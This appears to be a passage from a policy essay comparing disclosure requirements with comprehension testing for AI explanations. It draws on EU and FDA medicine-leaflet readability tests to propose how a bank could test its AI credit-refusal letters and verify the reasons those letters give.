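The same regulation weakened a duty in Article 4 that directly concerned people's knowledge. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to support the development of AI literacy, and the European Union added that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Its stated reasons for the change include the burden on smaller companies.

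### Medicine leaflets that have to pass a test

EU medicines law already requires what the AI Act leaves out. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the leaflet in a medicine's package must reflect consultations with target patient groups, to ensure that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The Commission's 2009 guideline on readability describes one way to do this:

1. The company tries out the questions on a few people, then tests the leaflet in two rounds of ten.
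2. The participants should include people who might struggle, such as those who don't use written documents at work.
3. Each participant answers about 12 to 15 questions on the most important points, with the leaflet in hand. They have to find the information and explain it in their own words.
4. The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it.

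Multiplying the two percentages gives 81%, which the guideline treats as 16 people out of 20. Every question has to reach this mark, though the 16 people can differ from question to question. A company therefore can't offset a badly understood overdose warning with a well-understood line about storage.

With a sample of only 20 people, a warning that 70% of the public would understand still has about a 24% chance of getting 16 or more correct answers. The test is more useful for finding serious problems than for measuring comprehension exactly.

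The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar guidance for medicines sold without a prescription, whose buyers may have no doctor to correct a misunderstanding. In a label comprehension study, people read the label and apply it to invented situations, such as deciding whether someone with a certain illness could take the medicine. Under the FDA's 2010 guidance, researchers set a target for each main message in advance, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do, instead of using a single pass mark. They also include people with limited literacy. The FDA may ask for separate studies of whether buyers choose and use the medicine correctly, since people can understand a warning and still ignore it.

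The bank could adapt the European method by giving 20 members of the public an invented refusal letter. It might ask them for the main reason for the refusal, whether paying off a credit card would change the decision, and how to appeal. The letter would pass if each question got at least 16 correct answers.

### Checking disclosure or testing comprehension

Disclosure is much easier to enforce. US credit rules require a lender to give specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. An inspector can read 500 letters, identify those that break this rule and show them to a court, and a second inspector should reach nearly the same result. Disclosure also helps people other than the applicant, because a journalist or a rival's engineer may spot a problem that no applicant would notice.

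In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for AI that analyses tissue samples. They judge transparency with a checklist of what the developer has disclosed, such as known failures and performance for different patient groups. They use a separate term, "causability", for whether an explanation gives a pathologist a useful causal understanding, and they judge this by whether experts agree with the explanation. A developer could therefore complete the checklist and still produce explanations that pathologists can't use.

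The experiments on people give a stronger reason not to rely on disclosure alone. Showing people all eight weights of the apartment-pricing model made them worse at predicting it, and people played worse after receiving accurate explanations of the hardest Island Game positions. Both the weights and the explanations would have counted as improvements on a checklist. Companies can also make the important facts hard to find in a complete disclosure, such as a website's terms of use.

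Comprehension tests need not be a large burden. The European guideline recommends keeping each leaflet interview under 45 minutes, so 20 interviews take at most 15 hours of participants' time. That is a lot for a small company with one chatbot but very little for a bank that sends thousands of refusals a month. The bank also wouldn't need to repeat the test each time it retrained its network, as long as its letters kept the same layout and gave the same kinds of reasons. Medicines regulators already allow something like this, called bridging, in which a company relies on the test of a sufficiently similar leaflet.

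More seriously, a comprehension test can't detect a false explanation, so a regulator who required only this test would encourage lenders to choose reasons that are easy to understand, whether or not they are true. Medicines regulators assess the evidence behind the leaflet separately. A financial regulator could likewise check the stated reasons by changing the inputs in a sample of refused applications and rerunning the network. It could then hold interviews only for the letter templates that pass.
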